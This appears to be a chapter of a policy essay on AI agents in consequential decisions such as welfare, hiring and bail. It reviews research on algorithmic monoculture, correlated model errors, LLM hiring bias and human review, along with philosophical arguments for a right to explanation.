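Financial regulators have a similar worry. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a meeting of a UK forum co-chaired by officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Members suggested that firms may use agents in material decisions and let them act across several systems. They also noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can make firms fail in the same way at the same time, even if their AI models differ. For some high-risk uses, they suggested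 circuit breakers, which automatically halt a system under conditions the firm sets in advance.

### The same rejection everywhere

If one employer wrongly rejects a good applicant, she can apply to another. That helps less if the other employer uses the same model. A single vendor can have many customers. In 2021, more than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on the hiring software company HireVue.

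*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a field of identical crops. The paper proves that monoculture can make decisions worse on average even without a comparable shock, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

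Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available. Two recruiters make separate mistakes, so the second firm relies on a different ranking from the first. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next available candidate from the same ranking, which contains the same mistakes.

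The proof starts with two firms and an algorithm just accurate enough that, if one firm uses it, the other does equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. A firm with a recruiter does better if its rival has one too, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both firms would therefore gain if they both switched from the algorithm to recruiters. But if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, so both use it and end up with worse hires than if both had used recruiters. The theorem requires that an independent opinion is more useful than an equally accurate shared one, and that weaker rivals leave better candidates behind.

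A shared algorithm that always ranked candidates correctly would not do this harm, because it would lead the two firms to the two best people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the possible loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market, but leaves open whether this holds in other models. But Kleinberg and Raghavan measure welfare as the total quality of the people hired, and that total could stay high while every firm rejects the same good applicant.

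Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people who get bad outcomes from every decision-maker by the share expected if those outcomes were independent. For example, suppose three employers each reject half of the same pool of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 12.5% of applicants (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) would be rejected by all three. If 25% are actually rejected by all three, the measure is 2.

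They then tested whether sharing training data makes this worse. Using German credit records and American census data, they trained several models on either the same examples or separate examples from the same source. The models that shared examples generally failed the same individuals more often. Accuracy was almost identical in both cases, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect on individuals was larger than the effect on racial groups, so a standard fairness audit by group could miss it too.

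Their results were less clear for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In an experiment with photos of celebrities, models that shared a foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. So sharing components doesn't always increase shared errors.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap is natural, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models also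 shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Two banks that buy from competing AI companies may therefore get judgements that are less independent than they think.

This also makes a second model less useful as a check on the first. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, partly because a grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. An automatic check in the welfare office could miss errors for the same reason.

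Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter, and 75% would get no interviews. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable, so these figures do not measure wrongful rejection.

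The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. A few strong applicants could not take all the jobs, so firms moved on to others. If all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found work also got jobs they liked better on average, since a favoured applicant could choose between several offers, but that average leaves out everyone who was not hired. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who sent one if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. The smaller advantage is fairer to people who can't apply widely, but it means that someone the model misjudges gains little by applying to more firms.

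The comforting part of this result depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so that one applicant's loss is another's gain. Many consequential decisions aren't like that. If a welfare office wrongly stops a benefit, no other claimant receives the money, and if every bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, another borrower doesn't necessarily get it instead.

### Language models as recruiters

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten openly available language models for bias in choosing between job applicants. They gave each model a vacancy and two applicant profiles, and asked which applicant to call back. They built the profiles from real labour market data for 76 occupations, then changed one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, leaving the qualifications unchanged. Each model made 121,600 choices.

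The researchers also compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called her back less than half the time.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, all applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Excluded, least affected demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
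| Excluded, most affected demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Variation in callbacks that qualifications explain | 9.3% | 16.5% |

Post-trained models gave more weight to qualifications, so they more often rated the same applicants as weaker. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the overall rise in exclusion to this agreement. But qualifications can't explain the differences between demographic groups, because the profiles were identical apart from demographics.

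Age was the main cause of those differences. After post-training, all ten models called back older applicants less often, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. On average, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Most models slightly favoured Black and female applicants, and post-training shifted those biases less consistently.

These models were fairly small and read short structured profiles instead of full CVs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to commercial hiring software. They also only answered a multiple-choice question, whereas an agent might search for information about an applicant or send a rejection.

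Larger commercial models have biases too, and these may not be stable. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 to recent frontier models, with 24,024 pairs of applications each. They adapted the method of an earlier field experiment in which researchers sent fictitious applications to large American employers. The racial bias reversed direction between older and newer generations of models. If an employer audits one version and corrects for its bias, the correction could therefore make the bias worse after an update. Members of the AI Consortium said that firms have limited control over their vendors' updates, which often come at short notice.

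Applicants use language models as well, and their choice of model can affect the result. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for ten jobs with fifty candidates each, and nine models judge them. The judges largely agreed on which models' letters they preferred, whatever the candidate's qualifications, and they favoured letters they had written themselves. Letters from models that run on the applicant's own computer did worse. An applicant who lost a job this way would be unlikely to guess why, and improving her qualifications would not remove the disadvantage.

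Gao and colleagues describe Workday's screening software as nearly universal among Fortune 500 companies. They report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the claims are true.

### How far firms let agents decide

The best official evidence on how firms use agents comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of the 196 firms that responded said they had already deployed AI agents, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. In most cases the agent recommends an action and a person decides. Even counting planned deployments, fewer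 than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that its detailed findings come from 105 firms that completed the full survey and do not represent the whole sector. If the 2% refers to those firms, it amounts to roughly two companies. The survey also leaves out welfare offices and other public bodies, where some of the worst cases happened.

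Fully automated decisions were already rare in the previous survey, in 2024. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is a share of firms, not of AI uses, so we can't compare them to tell whether autonomy has grown.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings in late 2025 at which banks and insurers discussed obstacles to using AI. Agents had made it harder to apply the idea of a human in the loop, and several participants wanted more emphasis on testing systems, monitoring them and limiting what they may do. These could be sensible controls, but a firm could adopt all of them without anyone reviewing an individual customer's case.

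Some of the conditions for shared errors also exist already. According to Lewis Silkin, 54% of the relationships firms reported with AI model suppliers were with the three largest suppliers.

Unreviewed decisions by agents are not yet normal in British finance, at least among the firms that answered. The harms in this section are mostly predicted from arithmetic and experiments, and firms still have time to act.

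### Consistency and speed

Defenders of automation can reply that people are inconsistent, as the Arkansas nurses may have been, and slow. A claimant who waits three months for a correct decision also goes without money during that time. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* only forecasts that AI will bring consumers better fraud detection and faster, more responsive services, but software can plainly process a claim faster than a person can.

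Consistency across employers can leave job applicants without alternatives. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms were responsible for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. That is unfair to people who apply to those firms, but they can find fairer treatment elsewhere. Although the worst employers might improve if every firm adopted the same mildly biased model, applicants would lose that option. Consistency is clearly good within one welfare office, where equal claims should get equal treatment, but its value across a whole labour market is less clear.

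Reviewing refusals does not have to delay approvals. In the example of a million claims, the agent could pay the 941,500 unflagged claims immediately and leave only the 58,500 flagged ones for caseworkers. At ten minutes per claim, the reviews would take 9,750 hours, or about six full-time caseworkers for a year. At an hour per claim, they would take about 37 caseworkers. The office should keep paying the benefit during the review so that honest claimants don't go without money while they wait.

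This works because the agent approves most claims. It would save much less time in hiring, where most decisions are rejections. If 200 people apply for one job, reviewing every rejection means having people check 199 applications.

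## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Having caseworkers check the 58,500 flagged claims protects honest claimants only if the caseworkers can tell which claimants are honest. Premise 5 is that reviewers correct enough errors to justify the cost. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect, but it varies a lot between tasks and reviewers.

### What makes review difficult

A caseworker with automation bias accepts the agent's output too readily. She may approve a stop order even though the bank statement in front of her labels the transfers "shopping, thanks", or overlook something, such as the existence of a sister, because the agent never mentioned it. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because they distrust automation. Telling caseworkers to be sceptical is therefore not enough, because they need to be sceptical in the cases where the agent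 is wrong.

Meaningful review requires information, time, competence and authority. The Arkansas nurses had met the people whose care they were assessing but had no authority to change the algorithm's result. The judge who sentenced Loomis had full authority but couldn't find out how COMPAS had weighed Loomis's record. In the welfare office, the caseworker needs the bank records and the claimant's explanation, because the agent's summary contains only what the agent selected as relevant. She also has to know how the benefit rules treat money from relatives.

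### People and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well people did it with the system's help. The review reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

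| People with AI, compared with | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
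| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People made better decisions with AI than without it, but on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a caseworker would.

The last two rows matter most for human review. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help only 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If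 that is right, a caseworker who understands benefit claims better than the agent will probably improve its decisions, and a caseworker who understands the claims less well may make the decisions worse.

However, these averages count every mistake equally, which a welfare office should not do. Suppose a caseworker can cancel the agent's order to stop someone's benefits but cannot issue one herself. If she misses an error, the claimant is no worse off than without review. She may also cancel a correct order, and then the office keeps paying someone who committed fraud. The office could reasonably accept some extra fraud to keep honest people from losing their income, even if its overall accuracy fell.

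Most of those experiments predate current language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results are in the same direction as the earlier review's and come from a different set of studies, so better models do not seem to have solved the problem.

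### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

One possible remedy is to have the AI explain its recommendation so that the reviewer can spot bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people recruited online, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

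Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer, and for the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either alone, at 89%. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to their overall accuracy (88%), nor did it in the other two tasks. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people shown an explanation did worse on the beer reviews and the logic questions, but better on the book reviews.

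Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to rely on the AI less because its mistakes on the book reviews were easy to see. They could learn this because they were told after every answer whether they had been right. A caseworker usually gets no such feedback. If she wrongly approves a stop order and the claimant never appeals, she won't find out that she made a mistake.

The 2024 review found that explanations had no significant effect, whereas the 2026 analysis found that people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI explained itself. These findings need not conflict with the experiment. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their average score. But the claimant needs a reviewer who disagrees with the agent when it is wrong.

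In one version of the explanations, the AI also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer when it was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, but this did not significantly improve accuracy overall, perhaps because people who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves.

### Overseeing a biased system

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

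It is less clear that automation bias explains the result. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) said the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. Both descriptions could be accurate, since someone choosing between two candidates would agree with the AI about half the time by chance. The fair AI reduced gender bias, though not nationality bias, so the advice had some influence. But many participants may have decided as they would have without it, with whatever prejudices they already had.

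Reviewers can also miss discrimination because it may be visible only across many cases. A recruiter who checks one rejected application can find a misread qualification, but she can't tell from that file whether the software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones with the same record. Detecting that requires a statistical audit that compares results for whole groups, which case-by-case review can't replace.

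### Judges and risk scores

Officials who decide without software also make mistakes, so it matters whether they would do better than the software. Bail is the best-studied example. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether he will return to court or commit a crime in the meantime.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it, rather than judges, had decided whom to jail before trial. The algorithm could have cut pretrial crime, which here includes missing a court date, by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by about 42% without any increase in crime. One problem appears to be that judges respond to details that seem informative but predict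 nothing.

Comparing a judge's decisions with an algorithm's is hard because of the selective-labels problem. Researchers can see how a defendant behaved before trial only if a judge released him. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, no one knows how he would have behaved. Researchers could estimate this from released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have jailed him for a reason that is not in the records, such as a threat he made in court. In that case, the estimate would make the algorithm look safer than it is.

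Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using differences in how often judges release defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90. The strict judge releases 80, and 12 of those miss court. The algorithm then picks the ten people with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers treat those ten as jailed. That leaves 80 people, the same number that the strict judge released, and the researchers know whether each of them missed court because the lenient judge released them all. If nine did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The method depends on the two judges receiving similar defendants, and it can't test an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

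Selective labels affect other consequential decisions too. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a welfare office may never learn that a claimant who didn't appeal was honest, so both can make many wrong decisions without knowing it.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who reviewed an algorithm's recommendations rather than deciding alone. The judges worked in one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, and could override the recommendation. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rate, 90% of the judges performed worse when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on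 both accuracy and fairness.

So letting judges override the algorithm probably made decisions less accurate in most of these courtrooms. The best judges, though, evidently used information that the algorithm lacked. An organisation that could identify such reviewers could give them more of the cases, but it has no reason to look for them if the rules accept any human reviewer.

An override can also look like an error when it reflects a disagreement about values. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores led judges sentencing people for serious crimes to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high predicted risk. A judge may do this because she thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old,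 even if he is more likely to reoffend.

Some field evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined parole officers who could depart from the supervision level that an algorithm recommended. When officers chose a stricter level, fewer parolees reoffended. This may be partly due to the closer supervision itself, rather than the officers' skill in choosing whom to supervise. In an American child welfare system, software sometimes gave call screeners a miscalculated risk score, which they rightly overrode in many cases. The screeners had other information about the family.

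A benefit caseworker may be in a better position to catch errors than a bail judge. The judge has to predict what someone will do, and more time won't reveal that. Whether a claimant's sister was paying for her shopping is a question about the past, so a caseworker can call the claimant and ask for a receipt. The poor record of judges' overrides is therefore stronger evidence against having people review predictions than against having them check facts.

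### False security and misplaced blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight could do harm if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. He contends that most of the evidence shows people cannot provide the protection these policies promise. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and makes the responsible vendors and policymakers less accountable.

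*Loomis* fits this argument well, since the court accepted a secret score partly because a judge would still make the decision. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that any planned oversight works, before the public approves its use. Agencies could still use human review, but they could no longer justify a doubtful system just by having a person sign off on its decisions.

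The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when a complex system fails. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator protects the system and the people who built it. If the caseworker approves 70 stop orders a day and one of them leaves a disabled woman without money, the caseworker's signature is on the order, and the manager who set the pace and the company that built the agent are harder to blame.

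Following an algorithm's recommendation can also protect a reviewer from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Her results are consistent with judges worrying less about blame because they could point to the recommendation if the defendant later committed a crime.

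These effects can both discourage a caseworker from overruling the agent, even though they seem to work in opposite directions. If she overrules it and is wrong, she takes the blame alone, but if she wrongly agrees, the software and everyone who relied on it share the blame with her.

A lawsuit in Minnesota alleges that an employer applied this kind of pressure deliberately. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private form of American public health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict to project how long patients will stay in nursing facilities after leaving the hospital. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that managers wanted clinical employees to keep stays within 1% of the projected number of days. The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees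 who departed from the projections, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. UnitedHealth Group denies them in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. The company also disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The judge dismissed several claims but let the patients and their families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions.

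The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records that could help show whether staff were pressured. These include records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for staff who recommended how much care patients should get. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, though this doesn't show what caused the increase.

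As of September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action. In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. That date may slip, because on 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others.

If the allegations are true, the staff had medical training and perhaps formal authority, but could lose their jobs for using them. An auditor who saw only that a qualified person had approved each decision would not know about that risk.

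### Conditions under which review could work

To make review useful, a welfare office could start by having the caseworker read the bank records and write down her own conclusion before she sees the agent's. This should reduce automation bias, because she can't defer to a conclusion she hasn't seen. The experiments in the 2024 review provide little evidence of how well this works, since in nearly all of them people decided after receiving the AI's input. It would help much less if the agent had selected the records, so the caseworker needs access to the whole account and some way to contact the claimant.

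The office could also divide the work differently, with the agent collecting the statements and adding up the transfers, and the caseworker deciding what the transfers were for. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That is a correlation, and the 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. Still, it makes sense to give each part of a task to whoever does it better.

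Caseworkers need few enough cases to investigate each one properly, and they must be able to overturn a decision without asking a manager or missing a target. If an office rewards speed, its staff are likely to approve almost everything, because cancelling a stop order usually means writing a justification.

The office should also record how often its caseworkers overrule the agent, although this rate is hard to interpret by itself. A rate of 1% could mean the agent is excellent or that nobody is reading the files, and a rate of 40% could come from careful review or from guessing.

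A better test mixes in cases whose answers the office already knows. Suppose the office adds 100 files from claimants it has confirmed are honest, with a stop order attached to each. If the caseworkers cancel only 40 of the orders, they are missing 60% of the errors. The office should also add confirmed frauds, because otherwise a caseworker who cancelled every order would get a perfect score. It would have to keep these test orders out of the live payment system.

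Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, concludes from such tests that nobody should rely on human oversight if it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. The office would then have to improve the review, restrict what the agent may do or stop using the agent for these decisions.

### What six minutes can reveal

If caseworkers spend six minutes on each of the 58,500 flags, the reviews take 5,850 hours, or about three and a half staff-years at 1,650 working hours a year.

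In six minutes, a caseworker can check that the bank account belongs to the claimant, read the agent's reasons and look at the transfers it cites. She might notice that the agent counted the same payment twice, or confused two people with the same name. She could not get a statement from the sister or wait for the claimant to find her receipts. So she could catch errors visible in the file, but would mostly miss those caused by evidence the agent never looked for.

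Even so, the review could be worth the cost. The table shows how the result changes with the share of the 49,500 wrongly flagged claimants that the caseworkers clear.

| Share cleared | Honest people who keep their benefit | Honest people who lose it | Staff time per honest person cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,950 | 44,550 | 71 minutes |
| 50% | 24,750 | 24,750 | 14 minutes |
| 90% | 44,550 | 4,950 | 8 minutes |

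Even at 10%, the office would spend little more than an hour of staff time to save each honest person's income. A single appeal might well take longer. Review takes so little time here because so many of the flags are wrong. If only one flag in a hundred were wrong, caseworkers would have to read 100 files to find one honest claimant, which would take ten hours even if they never missed an error. Review could therefore be hard to justify with a very accurate agent, unless the harm from each error is severe.

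In the 10% row, the office could truthfully tell a court that a person had reviewed every case, even though 44,550 honest people had lost their benefits.

Each caseworker would see about 16,500 flags a year and would have to overrule the agent on roughly 14,000 of them to be right. Few people would keep doing that without asking why the office was using the agent. If caseworkers rarely overruled it, the known-answer files would soon show that they were approving mistakes. If the office has re-decided a sample of cases and knows that about 85% of flags are wrong, it should tell caseworkers so from the start. That costs nothing and gives them a good reason to doubt the agent.

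The office could use the six minutes just to sort cases. Caseworkers would cancel obviously mistaken flags and send any they could not settle to a colleague for an hour's investigation, including a call to the claimant. If a third of the flags needed investigating, that would take another 19,500 hours, and the whole process would need about 15 staff-years for a million claims.

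## Why people may be owed reasons

Under Premise 4, explanations help people find and contest errors, but other tools can partly serve that purpose. A random sample can reveal errors, and a receipt can win an appeal. Several philosophers argue that institutions also owe people reasons on other grounds. Even if caseworkers caught every error, a claimant who had committed fraud could still ask why the office stopped her benefit. The philosophers disagree about the grounds, which affects what the office would have to tell her and whether it would have to tell anyone else.

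### Planning and self-defence

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officials arrest Josef K., never tell him the charge and execute him a year later. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) compares him with schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate teachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

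Vredenburgh thinks that Josef K. and the teachers lacked informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within the rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning to meet them and getting mistakes corrected. Her argument runs as follows:

1. When people cannot avoid an institution that has power over them, they have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
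2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

Therefore, people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The right to an explanation clearly applies to the welfare office, because a claimant can't take her claim elsewhere. It also applies to some private institutions, but Vredenburgh leaves open how many employers' decisions it covers.

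One objection is that people need evidence rather than explanations. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and that single piece of evidence was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency.

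Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most applicants would not have known how to interpret the score. To see what was wrong with the test, they would have needed to know why the employer thought it was relevant to the job. This is a good reply, but it also suggests that a free lawyer might have helped them as much as an explanation.

Providing useful explanations at a reasonable cost is a harder problem for Vredenburgh. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, a detailed one may be too complex to use, and one tailored to each person may be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules, provided by the institution or by experts available free of charge. The office would owe the claimant the rule it applied, the main reasons for applying it, and general information about what people have to do to meet the rule.

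Vredenburgh allows an institution to decide with a complex algorithm and explain the decision with simpler rules that approximate it. These rules give a claimant less than a full account of her case. They may also be wrong about her, and the letter explaining the decision would then misdirect her appeal. Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful, so Vredenburgh's argument seems to require at least a check that the simpler rules and the algorithm agree about the particular person. Even then, they might agree for different reasons.

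### A duty to the public

Suppose a town secretly appoints 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up a can that you didn't drop. The town did appoint him, but he can't prove it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, uses this example to argue that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

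His wider argument is about power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you:

1. Organisations that use AI to make decisions often exercise power over people.
2. Power is generally permissible only if organisations follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it.
3. They meet those standards only if the community that authorised them can tell that they do.
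4. The community can tell only if they can explain how they decide.

Therefore, they must be able to explain their decisions to the community.

The argument's most contestable claim is that secret power can't be legitimate. An office could follow every proper procedure without anyone knowing, just as a person can secretly keep a promise. Lazar replies that these procedures exist partly to make citizens and officials equals. If citizens can't tell whether officials are treating them as equals, he argues, they are not equals.

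The welfare office would have to be able to explain which rules the agent applied, what data it used, whether it treated similar people alike and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result. It would also have to identify the people responsible and who gave them their authority. It could explain decisions on demand instead of writing out an explanation for every one, and often an explanation of the whole system would be enough. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow the explanation.

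Lazar thinks the office owes this explanation mainly to the political community. The claimant belongs to that community, and Lazar thinks proper procedure includes letting her see the evidence and reasons against her. But if publishing the method would help people cheat, he would let the office explain it to the public's representatives instead. A parliamentary committee might then understand exactly how the agent picks out suspects while the claimant knows very little.

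Private companies may owe people less than public bodies do. Lazar thinks a company acting merely with the public's permission, as most do in a market, must show that it has this permission but may not have to meet the same procedural standards. However, a platform that enforces copyright law for the state has much the same duties as the state.

### Opacity and autonomy

The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job after a background-check company confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who had faced drug charges. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham compare her with Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her severely injured son to move into her apartment. A screening company told the building's manager that the son, who had never been convicted of a crime, had a disqualifying criminal record. The company gave no details, and the manager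 turned him away.

Taylor knew what the report accused her of, so she could try to disprove it. Arroyo didn't know what she had to disprove. An argument from autonomy covers both women:

1. Respecting people's autonomy means not withholding what they need to shape their lives by their own values.
2. When a decision seriously affects their lives, they need information about its grounds.
3. Opaque decisions withhold that information.

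Therefore, whoever controls the information should provide it, unless there is a good enough reason not to.

Rubel and colleagues say that people need this information for two purposes. The more obvious one is practical agency, or acting effectively on one's values. For this purpose, Taylor has a claim to any information that would help her correct the report or limit the damage. Her claim is stronger because the report is supposedly about her own conduct and because the system makes errors.

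The other is cognitive agency, or working out what to believe and feel about one's situation. It supports a claim to information even when nothing can change the outcome. Rubel and colleagues compare withholding information to telling a kind lie, which may spare someone's feelings and not affect what she does, but still keeps her from understanding her own life. On this view, even the claimant who committed fraud should learn why the office stopped her benefit.

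Cognitive agency usually requires less technical detail. A lawyer preparing an appeal might need to know how the agent works, while the claimant needs the main facts. Rubel and colleagues think Loomis got enough information for cognitive agency because the judge gave his own reasons for the sentence. That seems too generous, since one of those reasons was the secret score.

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) focuses on how unexplained decisions make it harder for people to plan. He imagines GOV-1, a program that selects people for government jobs from a questionnaire more reliably than any team of humans or rival software. It is fair, the government takes responsibility for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can have their applications reconsidered without AI. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student who hopes for a government job can't tell whether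 to work for higher grades or join an exchange programme, or whether either is worth the time away from her friends.

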